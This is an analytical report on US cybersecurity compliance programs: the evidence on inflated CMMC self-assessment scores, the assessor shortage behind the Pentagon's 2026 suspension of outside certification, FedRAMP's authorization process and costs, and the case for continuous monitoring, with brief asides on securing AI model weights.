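The budget figure comes from a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors by Merrill Research for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to defense contractors. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the contractors' average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier and the highest in the survey's five years. Yet the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell to 65 percent, from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024. MeriTalk (2026) specifies that this share covers only contractors that had submitted a score.

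The Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July, two months after the survey, although Poireault presents these doubts as following the suspension. The doubts more likely arose because contractors were preparing for outside assessments that would become a regular condition of award in November. Preparation reveals gaps, and people tend to be less sure of their answers when an outsider will check them. But the survey did not test this explanation, and CyberSheath benefits if contractors feel they need help.

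The survey's average of 51 is also far below the full score of 110, so many contractors are evidently willing to tell a pollster that they don't meet the standard. Before 2025 the average had never been above zero, which is hard to reconcile with the very high scores that Ellis saw in the government's database in 2022. The survey may have reached different firms, or some contractors may have been more candid with a pollster than with their customer.

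A second survey gives a more favorable but less believable picture. Kiteworks, which sells secure file-sharing software, questioned 273 organizations in the second half of July for its *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026). Of these, 96 percent were confident that their score would survive a review, but only 60 percent of the confident organizations had submitted a score that was still current. The rest had submitted no score or one that was out of date.

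The Kiteworks sample does not closely resemble the defense industry. About 64 percent of respondents said they needed Level 3, which the department expected to apply to about 1 percent of firms, and only 5 percent of respondents had fewer than 250 employees. The surveys' questions also differed, and "confident" is a lower bar than "very confident". The two surveys therefore can't establish how many contractors trust their scores, but both indicate that a contractor's confidence is poor evidence that its score is right.

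### Selection and deterrence

The settlements show that very large errors can sit in the government's database for years, but not how common such errors are. MORSECORP and LOGZONE are not evidence that contractors typically overstate their scores by 250 points, because the Justice Department has little reason to pursue a firm that claimed 104 and deserved 97. The department also has to learn of a case before it can bring one. The whistleblowers at MORSECORP and ILC Dover had both run their company's cybersecurity, so they knew what was missing. If the head of security believes a false score, there may be nobody to file a complaint.

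Court records don't show how often the law deters false scores. For example, they would not include a company that would have claimed 110 but posted 40 on its lawyer's advice. In the Kiteworks survey, 84 percent of respondents were concerned about liability for an inaccurate score, and 92 percent had sought some form of legal review. The threat of prosecution may therefore have prevented many false reports.

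But the threat is weak if firms rarely see it carried out. LOGZONE's settlement in June 2026 was the first publicly reported cybersecurity settlement of a fiscal year that had begun the previous October, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). Liability can also discourage firms from examining their own security too closely. MORSECORP got into trouble partly because it commissioned an honest assessment and then ignored it. Deliberate ignorance is no defense under the Act, but it is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a consultant's letter.

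Contractors have always risked penalties for false self-reports under the False Claims Act. The risk was lowest before 2021, when the Justice Department had not yet begun its campaign and contracting offices were not checking. All nine firms in the inspector general's audit fell short of the security requirements in that period. Once firms had to post scores and the Justice Department began to pursue false ones, many contractors admitted to low scores in surveys, while a few kept grossly inaccurate scores in the database. The penalties may have made contractors more honest, but nobody measured their honesty before and after.

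The evidence for outside checks is more direct. The checks found errors that firms had missed or concealed, and some firms then repaired their defenses. One contractor in the 2019 audit introduced multifactor login while the auditors were still at work. Ellis described a company that scored around −200 when DIBCAC first assessed it and later reached the middle of the two-digit range. MORSECORP went from −142 to 110 in 22 months, though a subpoena no doubt added pressure. These are hand-picked examples, and a better score does not necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Government assessors and a consultant with no certificate to award carried out the checks that exposed the false scores, so the results are weak evidence of how strict a C3PAO would be.

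Firms remain liable for inaccurate scores while outside certification is suspended, and Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that this risk may grow. The department could measure how often contractors' reports are wrong if it randomly selected some of the firms that it still assesses itself and published the scores those firms reported beside DIBCAC's.

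## CMMC's assessors, its costs and the 2026 suspension

The Defense Department could not send its own assessors to every contractor that holds CUI, so it left most assessments to private companies overseen by a private nonprofit, the Cyber AB. The arrangement grew quickly and had produced about 2,000 certificates by August 2026. But by then the department had suspended the rule that would have required tens of thousands of other firms to get one. Its main reasons were the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors.

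### Who checks the assessors

The Cyber AB authorizes C3PAOs, publishes the procedure they follow and enforces a code of professional conduct. GAO reports that the Cyber AB works under a no-cost contract dating from November 2020, so the department does not pay it.

A company that wants to become a C3PAO must first pass its own Level 2 assessment, conducted by DIBCAC, and meet every requirement. DIBCAC also assesses the Cyber AB's systems. The Cyber AB (2026) acknowledged in its response to the Pentagon's review of the program that some candidates fail. C3PAOs learn where their clients are weak, so it matters that they can protect their own networks. Passing shows that they can, but not that they are good at assessing other companies' networks.

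For that, the program relies largely on the training of individual assessors. A person first qualifies as a certified professional, who may join an assessment team but not make its final decisions, and can then become a certified assessor. The most experienced assessors can qualify to lead a team. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to run the training and certification. In December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional certification association, would take over, and the handover was due to end on April 1, 2026. The Cyber AB, which authorizes assessment companies, therefore no longer controls who is qualified to work for them.

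The CMMC regulation also bars consultants who help a firm prepare for an assessment from taking part in the firm's certification for the next three years. This keeps assessors from grading their own work, though the firm still chooses and pays its C3PAO. A firm that thinks its C3PAO was too strict can dispute the result with the C3PAO and then appeal to the Cyber AB. If the C3PAO was too lenient, neither it nor the firm has a reason to appeal.

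### How long the queue would have been

By a rough calculation, the program had too few assessors. The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies and expected about 35 percent of firms, or roughly 70,000, to need a C3PAO's certificate. Each assessment needs a lead, a second assessor and an outside reviewer. In December 2025, according to GAO, the program had 92 C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead. If the outside reviewer's part takes little time, the number of leads limits how many assessments can run at once.

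If each lead could complete 20 assessments a year, 290 leads could assess 5,800 firms a year. The rate of 20 is a guess, since a small firm with six computers in scope takes far less time to assess than a shipyard. At that rate, reaching all 70,000 firms would take 12 years, but a certificate lasts only three, so the leads would never catch up. At most 17,400 firms, about a quarter of those that needed a certificate, could hold a valid one at any time.

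The supply was growing, though. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 C3PAOs and more than 1,100 certified assessors. If the share of leads had stayed the same, about 500 of those assessors were leads. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of leads and the pace of their work.

| Lead assessors | Assessments per lead each year | Firms assessed each year | Years to assess 70,000 firms once | Most firms that could hold a valid certificate |
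|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 (December 2025) | 10 | 2,900 | 24 | 8,700 |
| 290 (December 2025) | 20 | 5,800 | 12 | 17,400 |
| 500 (August 2026, estimated) | 20 | 10,000 | 7 | 30,000 |
| 500 (August 2026, estimated) | 40 | 20,000 | 3.5 | 60,000 |
| 1,170 (enough for everyone) | 20 | 23,400 | 3 | 70,000 |

At 20 assessments a year, the program would need about 1,170 leads and as many second assessors, or more than 2,300 people before counting reviewers. This fits the view of the experts quoted by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, who wanted thousands of assessors in place of the "around 100" that the program had. (The figure of 100 matches the number of companies, not the number of people.)

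The actual pace was about 2,000 certifications since early 2025, or roughly 1,300 a year, which is much slower than any row of the table. But most contracts did not yet require a certificate, so this pace probably reflects demand more than assessors' capacity.

The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the three-year rollout was due to finish. That was plausible, but it would not have prevented a long queue. On the estimates above, the program gained about 27 leads a month between December and August. At that rate it would have had about 1,200 by November 2028, enough to renew 70,000 certificates every three years. But the leads would have completed only about 39,000 assessments by then. Another 2,000 firms already had certificates, so about 29,000 would still have been waiting when the requirement reached every covered contract.

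The figures for both supply and demand in this calculation could be wrong. Every assessor must pass a government background investigation, which takes several months, and the Cyber AB blamed these investigations for a bottleneck. It noted that FedRAMP does not require them for assessors of its low and moderate tiers, and that contractors' own staff handle CUI without them. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, large contractors had begun to require Level 2 from subcontractors that held no CUI, in case they received some later. That would lengthen the queue, though any small firms that gave up defense work would shorten it.

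The department had not planned for a shortage of assessors. In March 2026 GAO found that the department's plans for CMMC covered six of the seven elements of a comprehensive strategy and only part of the seventh, which concerns outside factors that could derail the program. Officials said they had not assessed these factors because they could not control them, and had not known they needed to document them. They expected to handle any problems by waiving the assessment requirement. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if frequent, could defeat the purpose of assessing contractors. A January 2025 memo also advised against waivers for work that requires a contractor with a security clearance, so such a contractor's suppliers would have needed certificates even if no assessor was available. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for outside factors, and four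 months later it cited the shortage as a reason to suspend the requirement.

### What the money pays for

Complaints about the cost of CMMC often combine the cost of security with the cost of assessment. The Defense Department counted only assessment as a cost of CMMC, because contractors with CUI had already agreed to put the 110 requirements in place. When it announced the simpler version of the program in 2021, it estimated that assessments would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

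According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimates that a small company's first Level 2 certification costs about $102,000. Less than a third of this, about $31,000, goes to the C3PAO. The other $71,000 covers the company's own work in preparing for the assessment, writing documents and taking part. Some of that $71,000 should not count as a cost of outside assessment, because a company that assessed itself conscientiously would also have to gather evidence and write a security plan.

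Advocates for small business give larger estimates. According to CSIS, the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, estimates that the total cost can reach about $594,000. If the two estimates are comparable, the assessment accounts for about a sixth of the total, and most of the rest pays for safeguards such as encryption, new login systems, monitoring and security staff. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the combined cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion.

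The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements and listed its expenses. It hired an outside company to run and secure its systems, bought a version of Microsoft's cloud software meant for government work, and paid for a mock assessment. Staff across the organization also spent a long time writing the documents. The Cyber AB pointed out that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses and that they met the standard largely without complaint. This is fair evidence that a small business can meet it, but most small businesses, unlike C3PAOs, do not employ cybersecurity experts.

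A firm that had long ignored the requirements would face the full cost of compliance at once, and would naturally blame CMMC. The government replies that the firm's contracts already required it to spend this money, which is correct but little help to a company deciding whether to stay in the defense business. Callye Keen, who runs a small manufacturer in Virginia, said the business has to choose every year between compliance and another machine, robot or engineer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*.

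Contractors can recover some of the expense. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) reported that Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official, expected firms to pass their costs on to the government in their rates. But CSIS notes that a company with a fixed-price contract must build the expense into future bids, and that a newcomer may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it wins any work. This gives established contractors an advantage over the new suppliers that the Pentagon wants to attract.

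Leading AI developers could not make the same complaint, because even the SBA's $594,000 is less than 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. Defending against foreign intelligence services would likely cost far more than meeting CMMC's 110 requirements, but the cost of assessing those defenses should not determine whether to require assessments.

### The July suspension

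On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its undersecretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin on November 10. Davies argued that high costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense contracts, MeriTalk reports. Davies said there were too few assessors to do the work by November (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). In a memorandum, Davies also called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*).

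The suspension also covered outside certification requirements that some Pentagon offices had introduced early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove any requirement for certification by a C3PAO or DIBCAC from open solicitations as soon as practicable. They had to remove it from existing contracts before extending them or at the next scheduled amendment.

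Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and report their own scores. In the meantime, the department is using ten basic standards, called "Brilliant at the Basics", as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

The shortage of assessors was real, and it was a good reason to delay the November deadline for most firms. It is a weaker reason to remove the requirement from contracts whose bidders already have certificates. It also doesn't fully explain the removal of Level 3 assessments, which government employees carry out, although a firm needs a C3PAO's certificate before it can apply for one. The suspension spares contractors the cost of outside assessment, which is smaller than the cost of the safeguards themselves. Contractors are still required to pay for the safeguards, but without outside checks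 some may not implement them.

A new task force had 60 days to review the program, and the department asked the industry for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and more than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some level of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). One supporter, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, argued that the scarcity of C3PAOs was raising the price of certification.

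The wording of the department's request makes the majority less impressive. The request was titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the Defense Industrial Base", and it asked first about the five "most prohibitive" costs and burdens. People who find a rule expensive also have more reason to respond than those who find it tolerable. The responses should be a good guide to what costs contractors money, but they cannot show whether the checks are worth it.

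The complaints about CMMC do not clearly blame its assessors. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, summarizes an October investigation by Federal News Network. The investigation examined the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. If the summaries are accurate, much of what contractors wanted relief from was the standard itself or the Pentagon's inconsistent marking of CUI, and suspending outside assessments would not fix either problem.

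### Checks that expire as soon as they are made

Davies's deeper objection was that CMMC establishes only whether a firm complied on the day it was assessed. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said, arguing that checks should be continuous and keep up with the threat. Davies added that CMMC was meant to protect data and did nothing to keep a factory running during an attack.

This is a sound criticism of a certificate that lasts three years. But it applies at least as strongly to the Level 2 self-assessment that the department kept, which follows the same three-year cycle without an outside assessor. A better remedy than removing the C3PAO would be to collect evidence regularly between assessments, as FedRAMP has begun to do for cloud services.

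The Cyber AB, the assessors' own organization, largely agrees with Davies here. It points out that paying for a full reassessment after every significant change discourages firms from modernizing their networks. It proposes that C3PAOs monitor firms continuously and, after a change, assess only what has changed. It also recommends adding penetration tests and requirements for factory equipment, as long as the government makes the tests affordable. Certification would then cover several of the gaps Davies complained of, but it would also cost more.

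### The case for keeping outsiders

The two sides disagree on the central question. The Cyber AB argues that the department has three ways to check contractors: trust their self-assessments, inspect them itself or use private assessors. It says that self-assessment has proven a failure, even with the threat of the False Claims Act, and that a government workforce large enough to inspect contractors is infeasible, so private assessors are the only remaining option.

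The record of inflated scores supports the first step of this argument. CSIS also cites a 2022 inspector general review of ten research contractors, which found that all ten had violated the standard. MITRE (2024), a research organization whose own networks several government bodies have assessed, likewise called independent, in-person audits a "fundamental necessity" in its comment on the CMMC rule. The second step is also reasonable for 70,000 firms, though it would be much weaker for an industry with only a handful of companies.

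The Cyber AB has an interest in the answer, because it has little to do without outside certification. But its most persuasive evidence is an admission against that interest. Before DIBCAC's outside checks, the Cyber AB assessed itself, and it now concedes that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that those checks provided. It blames a conflict of interest that exists in any company. The staff who report on security are usually responsible for it, so every gap they report may look to their bosses like their own failure. If the organization in charge of CMMC assessments could not assess itself properly, even an honest machine shop is unlikely to do better.

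The same conflict would exist at an AI developer, where the security team might have to tell executives that a model's weights were too poorly protected for a launch to go ahead.

Most reform proposals would keep outside assessors but make them cheaper or use them less. The Cyber AB wants to cut the minimum team from three certified assessors to two, counting the outside reviewer. This would help most with assessments of small, well-organized firms, but it would leave one person to examine and interview, with no colleague present to question that person's judgment. The Cyber AB would also replace the government's background investigations with commercial ones and give firms credit for other accredited security certificates. CSIS suggests loans and grants for small firms, narrower use of the CUI label, and discouraging large contractors from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 would be enough.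 Several states, including Connecticut and Massachusetts, already subsidize compliance.

The department's request also asked which safeguards reduce risk the most. The Cyber AB ranked multifactor login first, followed by access limits, logging and monitoring, and prompt repair of known vulnerabilities. It thought detailed documentation gave the least security for the effort. Assessing only the most important safeguards would be quicker, but firms would have less reason to maintain the others.

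The suspension has also shown that a government that relies on private assessors needs to give them steady work. More than 100 companies invested in becoming C3PAOs because the Pentagon had promised a market, but the suspension came four months before most of the customers were due. The Cyber AB warned that its assessors might not survive another long wait for new rules, and asked that existing certificates keep their value. A program for AI developers would have few customers to begin with, so it could not count on the market to keep trained assessors in business during a pause.

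### What the task force proposed in October

The review was due to finish in mid-September. In July, Davies had promised about 15 more days to compile the recommendations and hoped to publish the report soon afterward. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

According to Hive Systems, the task force suggested more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Changes that could take longer included credit for work done under other security standards, different deadlines for closing gaps and a move to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. According to GAO, adding the new revision to training and exams could take up to a year once the rules were final. The task force also discussed restarting the second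 phase in a narrower form. As of October 30, the department had not approved any of these options or set a new date for outside certification.

Restarting the program for fewer firms would deal with the assessor shortage better than suspending it indefinitely. About 500 lead assessors, each completing 20 assessments a year, could keep some 30,000 firms certified, because each certification lasts three years. The department would have to decide which 30,000 firms hold the information an enemy most wants, and to identify them it would first need to mark its CUI properly.

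## FedRAMP's authorization of cloud services for federal use

The Defense Department needs tens of thousands of assessments because each contractor keeps the government's information on its own network. A cloud service is one system with many customers, so a single assessment could serve every agency that rents it. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP to make that possible and calls the approach "do once, use many times", according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

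### From a memorandum to a law

In 2010 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. A company with ten federal customers could then face ten separate security reviews. OMB created FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011, partly to end this duplication.

Congress put the program into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The act, codified in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires an agency to check whether a service already has an authorization before starting to grant one. The agency must presume any existing assessment adequate and, where practicable, reuse it. An agency head can still add requirements by finding a "demonstrable need" for them. An agency that considers the existing evidence wholly or substantially deficient must record its reasons. These provisions expire in December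 2027 unless Congress renews them.

In July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, Young's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). The new memorandum applies FedRAMP to cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf, and exempts search engines, social media and some other services. Until then, either an agency or a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA could approve a service. The memorandum ended approval by the board and let FedRAMP's director approve services that no agency had sponsored.

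In May 2026, FedRAMP began calling its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization", to avoid confusion with the separate approval that each agency gives, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. It also replaced the low, moderate and high impact levels with Classes A to D. Class C is the closest to moderate, according to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (2026). Most published figures on the traditional route still use the older terms.

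### One service through the traditional route

Suppose a company sells online software for handling job applications, and a federal agency wants to use it for hiring.

The first step is to choose an impact level based on how much harm an intruder could do by reading the information, altering it or disabling the service. The software would hold applicants' addresses and employment histories, and a leak could seriously harm the applicants, so the moderate level would probably fit. The level determines how many security controls the company needs. FedRAMP takes these from NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalogue larger than the standard behind CMMC. The table shows the number of controls at each level, from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*, and GAO's count of how often the 24 largest agencies used services at that level.

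| Impact level | Harm from a compromise | Controls | Share of agencies' uses, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, tailored for simple software | Limited | 156, of which the assessor tests 66 and the provider attests to 90 | 6% |
| Low | Limited | 156 | 1% |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 | 76% |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 410 | 17% |

For simple software, then, FedRAMP accepts the provider's word for more than half of the controls. FedRAMP and CMMC divide up safeguards differently, so having 323 controls at the moderate level, compared with CMMC's 110 requirements, does not make FedRAMP three times as strict. Some of the controls would help protect model weights. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) for Class C include recording where information is located and analyzing network traffic for signs that someone is secretly copying data out.

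Next the company draws the authorization boundary, which is FedRAMP's name for the assessment scope. It would include the hiring software, its database and the tools administrators use to manage them. The software probably runs on servers rented from a larger cloud company. If that company already has an authorization, reviewers should presume that its assessment is adequate too, so nobody has to re-examine the data center for each product that runs in it.

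Many providers build a separate version of their service for the government. Four told GAO that duplicating functions such as vulnerability management across both versions was costly, and Young's memorandum discourages separate versions. If an AI developer built one, the authorization would not cover any copies of its model weights on commercial or research systems, because those systems would be outside the authorization boundary.

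The company then describes its controls in a system security plan, including any planned but not yet put in place. It also hires a 3PAO, a private organization that FedRAMP recognizes as an assessor. The 3PAO writes an assessment plan with the agency's input, examines the service and reports the results. Unlike CMMC Level 2, FedRAMP requires penetration tests, even for Class B, whose list of controls closely matches that of the old low level. Class C adds an independent testing team and exercises in which specialists imitate a real attack.

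Testing nearly always finds something. The company lists the weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", which it uses to track them until it has fixed them. For the hiring software, one entry might be an outdated component that the company needs six months to replace. (The lists of controls for Classes B and C no longer include this plan, though FedRAMP has separate rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities.)

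The agency's staff review the security plan, the 3PAO's test plan and report, and the list of weaknesses. They question the company and the 3PAO about any problems and analyze the remaining risk. If the agency's authorizing official finds that risk acceptable, they sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's own office then reviews the 3PAO's test plan and report, and may ask for further fixes before it lists the service as authorized. Other agencies can rely on the same documents, but each must still issue its own authorization to operate. The company must also send regular evidence, traditionally monthly, that its controls still work.

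The 2026 rules keep this sequence but add deadlines. When the company applies to FedRAMP, the 3PAO's assessment must be no more than three months old. The 3PAO can update an older assessment by reviewing what has changed, but after nine months the company needs a new one. The sponsoring agency has to sign before the company can apply, so a slow agency could force the company to pay for a second assessment. These deadlines become mandatory for new applicants on the traditional route in January 2027. Few applicants will face them, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications on that route on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

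### An official who can accept known flaws

Under CMMC, the private assessor decides whether a firm passes, and the scoring rules leave little room for judgment. A FedRAMP assessor only reports its findings, and government officials make the decision. Under Young's memorandum, the agency's authorizing official decides what risk is acceptable for the agency, and FedRAMP's director decides what is acceptable in a service with a FedRAMP authorization.

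These officials can approve a service with known flaws. For example, if only two administrators can reach the hiring software's outdated component and the company watches their accounts closely, an official might decide that this is safe enough for six months. Officials can also accept a different safeguard in place of a required one if it protects the information equally well. CMMC, by contrast, allows only the exceptions its rules define.

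FedRAMP is more lenient than CMMC on some points but stricter on encryption. GAO noted in 2024 that providers had to use encryption that met the federal validation standard to receive an authorization, and that two providers had to change their encryption to comply. CMMC lets a contractor hold a conditional certificate while it fixes encryption that does not meet the standard.

Leaving the decision to an official makes sense because the official knows how badly the agency needs the service and what information the agency will put into it. A points system cannot take either into account. The official can also catch a careless or lenient assessment by reading the evidence, which no government official routinely does at CMMC Level 2.

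But an official can also accept a risk that nobody has properly measured. As Dudley and Burke reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (2026), FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product although the company had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. In 2024 the government's reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for the product's security. An official who accepts a listed flaw with a repair date can judge the risk, but here the reviewers did not know enough to say what the flaws were. CMMC's rigidity would help in such a case, because its assessors cannot finish without an up-to-date security plan.

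A lenient FedRAMP authorization is more serious than a lenient CMMC certificate because many agencies may rely on the same authorization, while the certificate affects only the information that one contractor holds. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the current rules, forbids agencies to add security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. This protects providers from repeated extra demands, but it makes it harder for a cautious agency to correct another agency's mistake. FedRAMP can conduct a special review of an existing authorization, but its governing board must approve the review first.

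When an agency official accepts a risk to federal information, the agency has a stake in the outcome. The harm from stolen model weights could spread much more widely, so no single agency would be the obvious one to accept that risk.

### Sponsors and assessors

A provider on the traditional route needs a sponsor, an agency willing to conduct the first review. Four of the providers that GAO questioned had trouble finding one. Agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to pay for sponsorship, which could include hiring staff or contractors. Five of the six agencies in the study said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorization. Each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first, since the sponsor does the most work and later agencies can reuse it. In FedRAMP's survey for fiscal year 2022, providers and assessors called the need for a sponsor a "major pain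 point".

Authorization by FedRAMP's director is meant to solve this problem. In August 2026, FedRAMP also opened a temporary path for some traditional-route providers that had lost their sponsors.

The provider chooses and pays its third-party assessment organization (3PAO). The board of chief information officers used to set the criteria for accrediting these organizations. In August 2023 FedRAMP updated the training that 3PAOs must complete before taking part in assessments, including lessons on documenting evidence. It also planned to begin reviewing 3PAOs' assessments that October to check whether the organizations employed qualified people.

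The training responded to a complaint that 3PAOs interpreted the requirements inconsistently. Two providers told GAO this, and one of them said that the interpretation could greatly increase its costs. Another provider had difficulty finding a 3PAO that suited its priorities and budget. These are only a few companies, and they have an interest in cheaper assessments, so their experiences do not show that 3PAOs are generally unreliable, but they do suggest that a provider may have reason to shop around for an assessor.

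FedRAMP's 2026 rules make clear that the provider is responsible for the accuracy of everything it submits, including information from its 3PAO. The provider must also submit its own application. FedRAMP used to let 3PAOs apply on their clients' behalf, which caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

### Costs, and how far to trust them

Eight providers gave GAO estimates of what they had spent to obtain authorizations between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged roughly $1.5 million. One provider estimated that it spent $367,000 on the 3PAO alone. That is about 12 times the $31,000 that the Pentagon expects a small contractor to pay a C3PAO, though one provider's cost may not be typical.

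Most of the sponsoring agencies' estimates of their own spending were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, with a low of $12,000 and a high of $706,000.

These figures show that an authorization often costs a provider hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but they are not reliable enough to compare one provider or agency with another. Most are estimates made afterward, and they cover different things. Four providers left out the cost of labor and contractors, while three included the cost of rebuilding their systems to meet federal requirements. Two agencies counted the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the cloud service. The Department of Veterans Affairs applied an average of $380,000 to each of the 27 services it had sponsored, whereas the Small Business Administration estimated $18,000 for each of its two. The services may have differed, but different accounting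 methods probably explain part of this twentyfold gap.

GAO warned that without consistent data OMB could not tell whether its reforms were reducing costs. In response, Young's memorandum ordered agencies to report what they spend on authorizations, and GAO considers its recommendation fulfilled. But the order applies only to agencies, and by GAO's figures providers bear most of the cost. In January 2026 FedRAMP asked for public comments on reporting assessment costs, according to its log of changes (2026).

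### Speed, growth and reuse

Providers and agencies complained to GAO about delays. One provider waited several months for the board of chief information officers to answer its requests for an update. Agencies said that providers often submitted incomplete documents and did not always understand the process.

The size of the queue gives a rough idea of how long an authorization took. In April 2023, 92 services were seeking authorization, and in fiscal year 2024 FedRAMP authorized only 49, according to MeriTalk (2025). At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken nearly two years. FedRAMP then sped up, authorizing 118 services in the first ten months of fiscal year 2025, according to its July 2025 update. When the total passed 500 in 2026, 75 services were in progress, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services*. At the 2025 pace, that queue would take about six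 months to clear. These estimates exclude the time providers spend preparing before they join the queue, and they ignore providers that give up. The later figures may also include services on the faster 20x route, which relies more on automated evidence.

The number of authorized services grew from 300 in April 2023 to 557 in November 2026, according to the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalogue. Of these, 37 came through 20x. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wants the catalogue to list thousands of services.

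Agencies reuse FedRAMP assessments. The 24 largest agencies had used FedRAMP authorizations 390 times by June 2017, 926 times by July 2019 and 1,478 times by April 2023. The 2023 total is about five uses per authorized service, so without reuse the government would have needed roughly five times as many assessments. However, for the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, reported using cloud services that the program had not authorized.

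It is harder to measure whether FedRAMP makes services more secure. In a survey GAO published in 2019, almost half of the 24 agencies said the program had improved the security of their data, but this was their opinion, not a count of break-ins. It has also become harder to track how well reuse is working, because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in July 2026.

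## FedRAMP 20x and the move from periodic to continuous assessment

The Pentagon objects that CMMC's three-year certificates describe only the day of the assessment. The same objection applies to any point-in-time assessment. The usual remedy is continuous monitoring, which means collecting evidence regularly or automatically between assessments. FedRAMP's traditional route includes some continuous monitoring, but FedRAMP 20x, a new route GSA announced in March 2025, relies on it much more heavily.

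### Three rhythms of checking

In the three years between a C3PAO's assessments, CMMC relies on the contractor's yearly affirmation, and no outsider has to look.

A cloud company on FedRAMP's traditional route must pass a 3PAO's assessment every year, and it scans its systems for known vulnerabilities every month. A scan can find an outdated component, but it won't detect that a former employee's account still works. Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*, the company itself reports on its security to the agencies that use the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* acknowledges that most people in the program had come to treat "continuous monitoring" as another name for vulnerability scans. FedRAMP now calls the duty "ongoing certification" and has broadened it.

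FedRAMP 20x keeps the yearly outside assessment and adds automated checks that cover much more than outdated software. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies to complete these checks every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones. Checks on anything other than machines, such as staff procedures, were due every three months.

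### How long a failure stays hidden

If a control fails at a random moment and only the next check reveals it, the failure stays hidden on average for half the interval between checks. The last column of the table shows the average delay if each check has only a 50% chance of detecting the failure.

| Check | Interval | Average delay | Average delay if a check misses half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
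| CMMC Level 2 assessment | 3 years | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| FedRAMP's yearly assessment | 1 year | 6 months | 18 months |
| 20x pilot, staff and procedures | 3 months | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
| Traditional FedRAMP scan | 1 month | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 20x pilot, machines, low impact | 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 20x pilot, machines, moderate impact | 3 days | 1.5 days | 4.5 days |

In general, a failure goes undetected for an average of T × (1/p − ½), where T is the interval between checks and p is the chance that a check detects the failure. Finding the failure takes 1/p checks on average, and the first check comes an average of half an interval after the failure occurs.

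Thoroughness can matter as much as frequency. If an assessor checks three of the machine shop's 30 laptops at random every three years, they will take an average of 28.5 years to find the only unencrypted one. A program that reads the settings of all 30 every three days will find it in an average of a day and a half.

The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to find the failure. But an automated check that misses a failure because of a mistake in its code will miss it every time, so running it more often doesn't help, whereas a human assessor might look somewhere else the next year.

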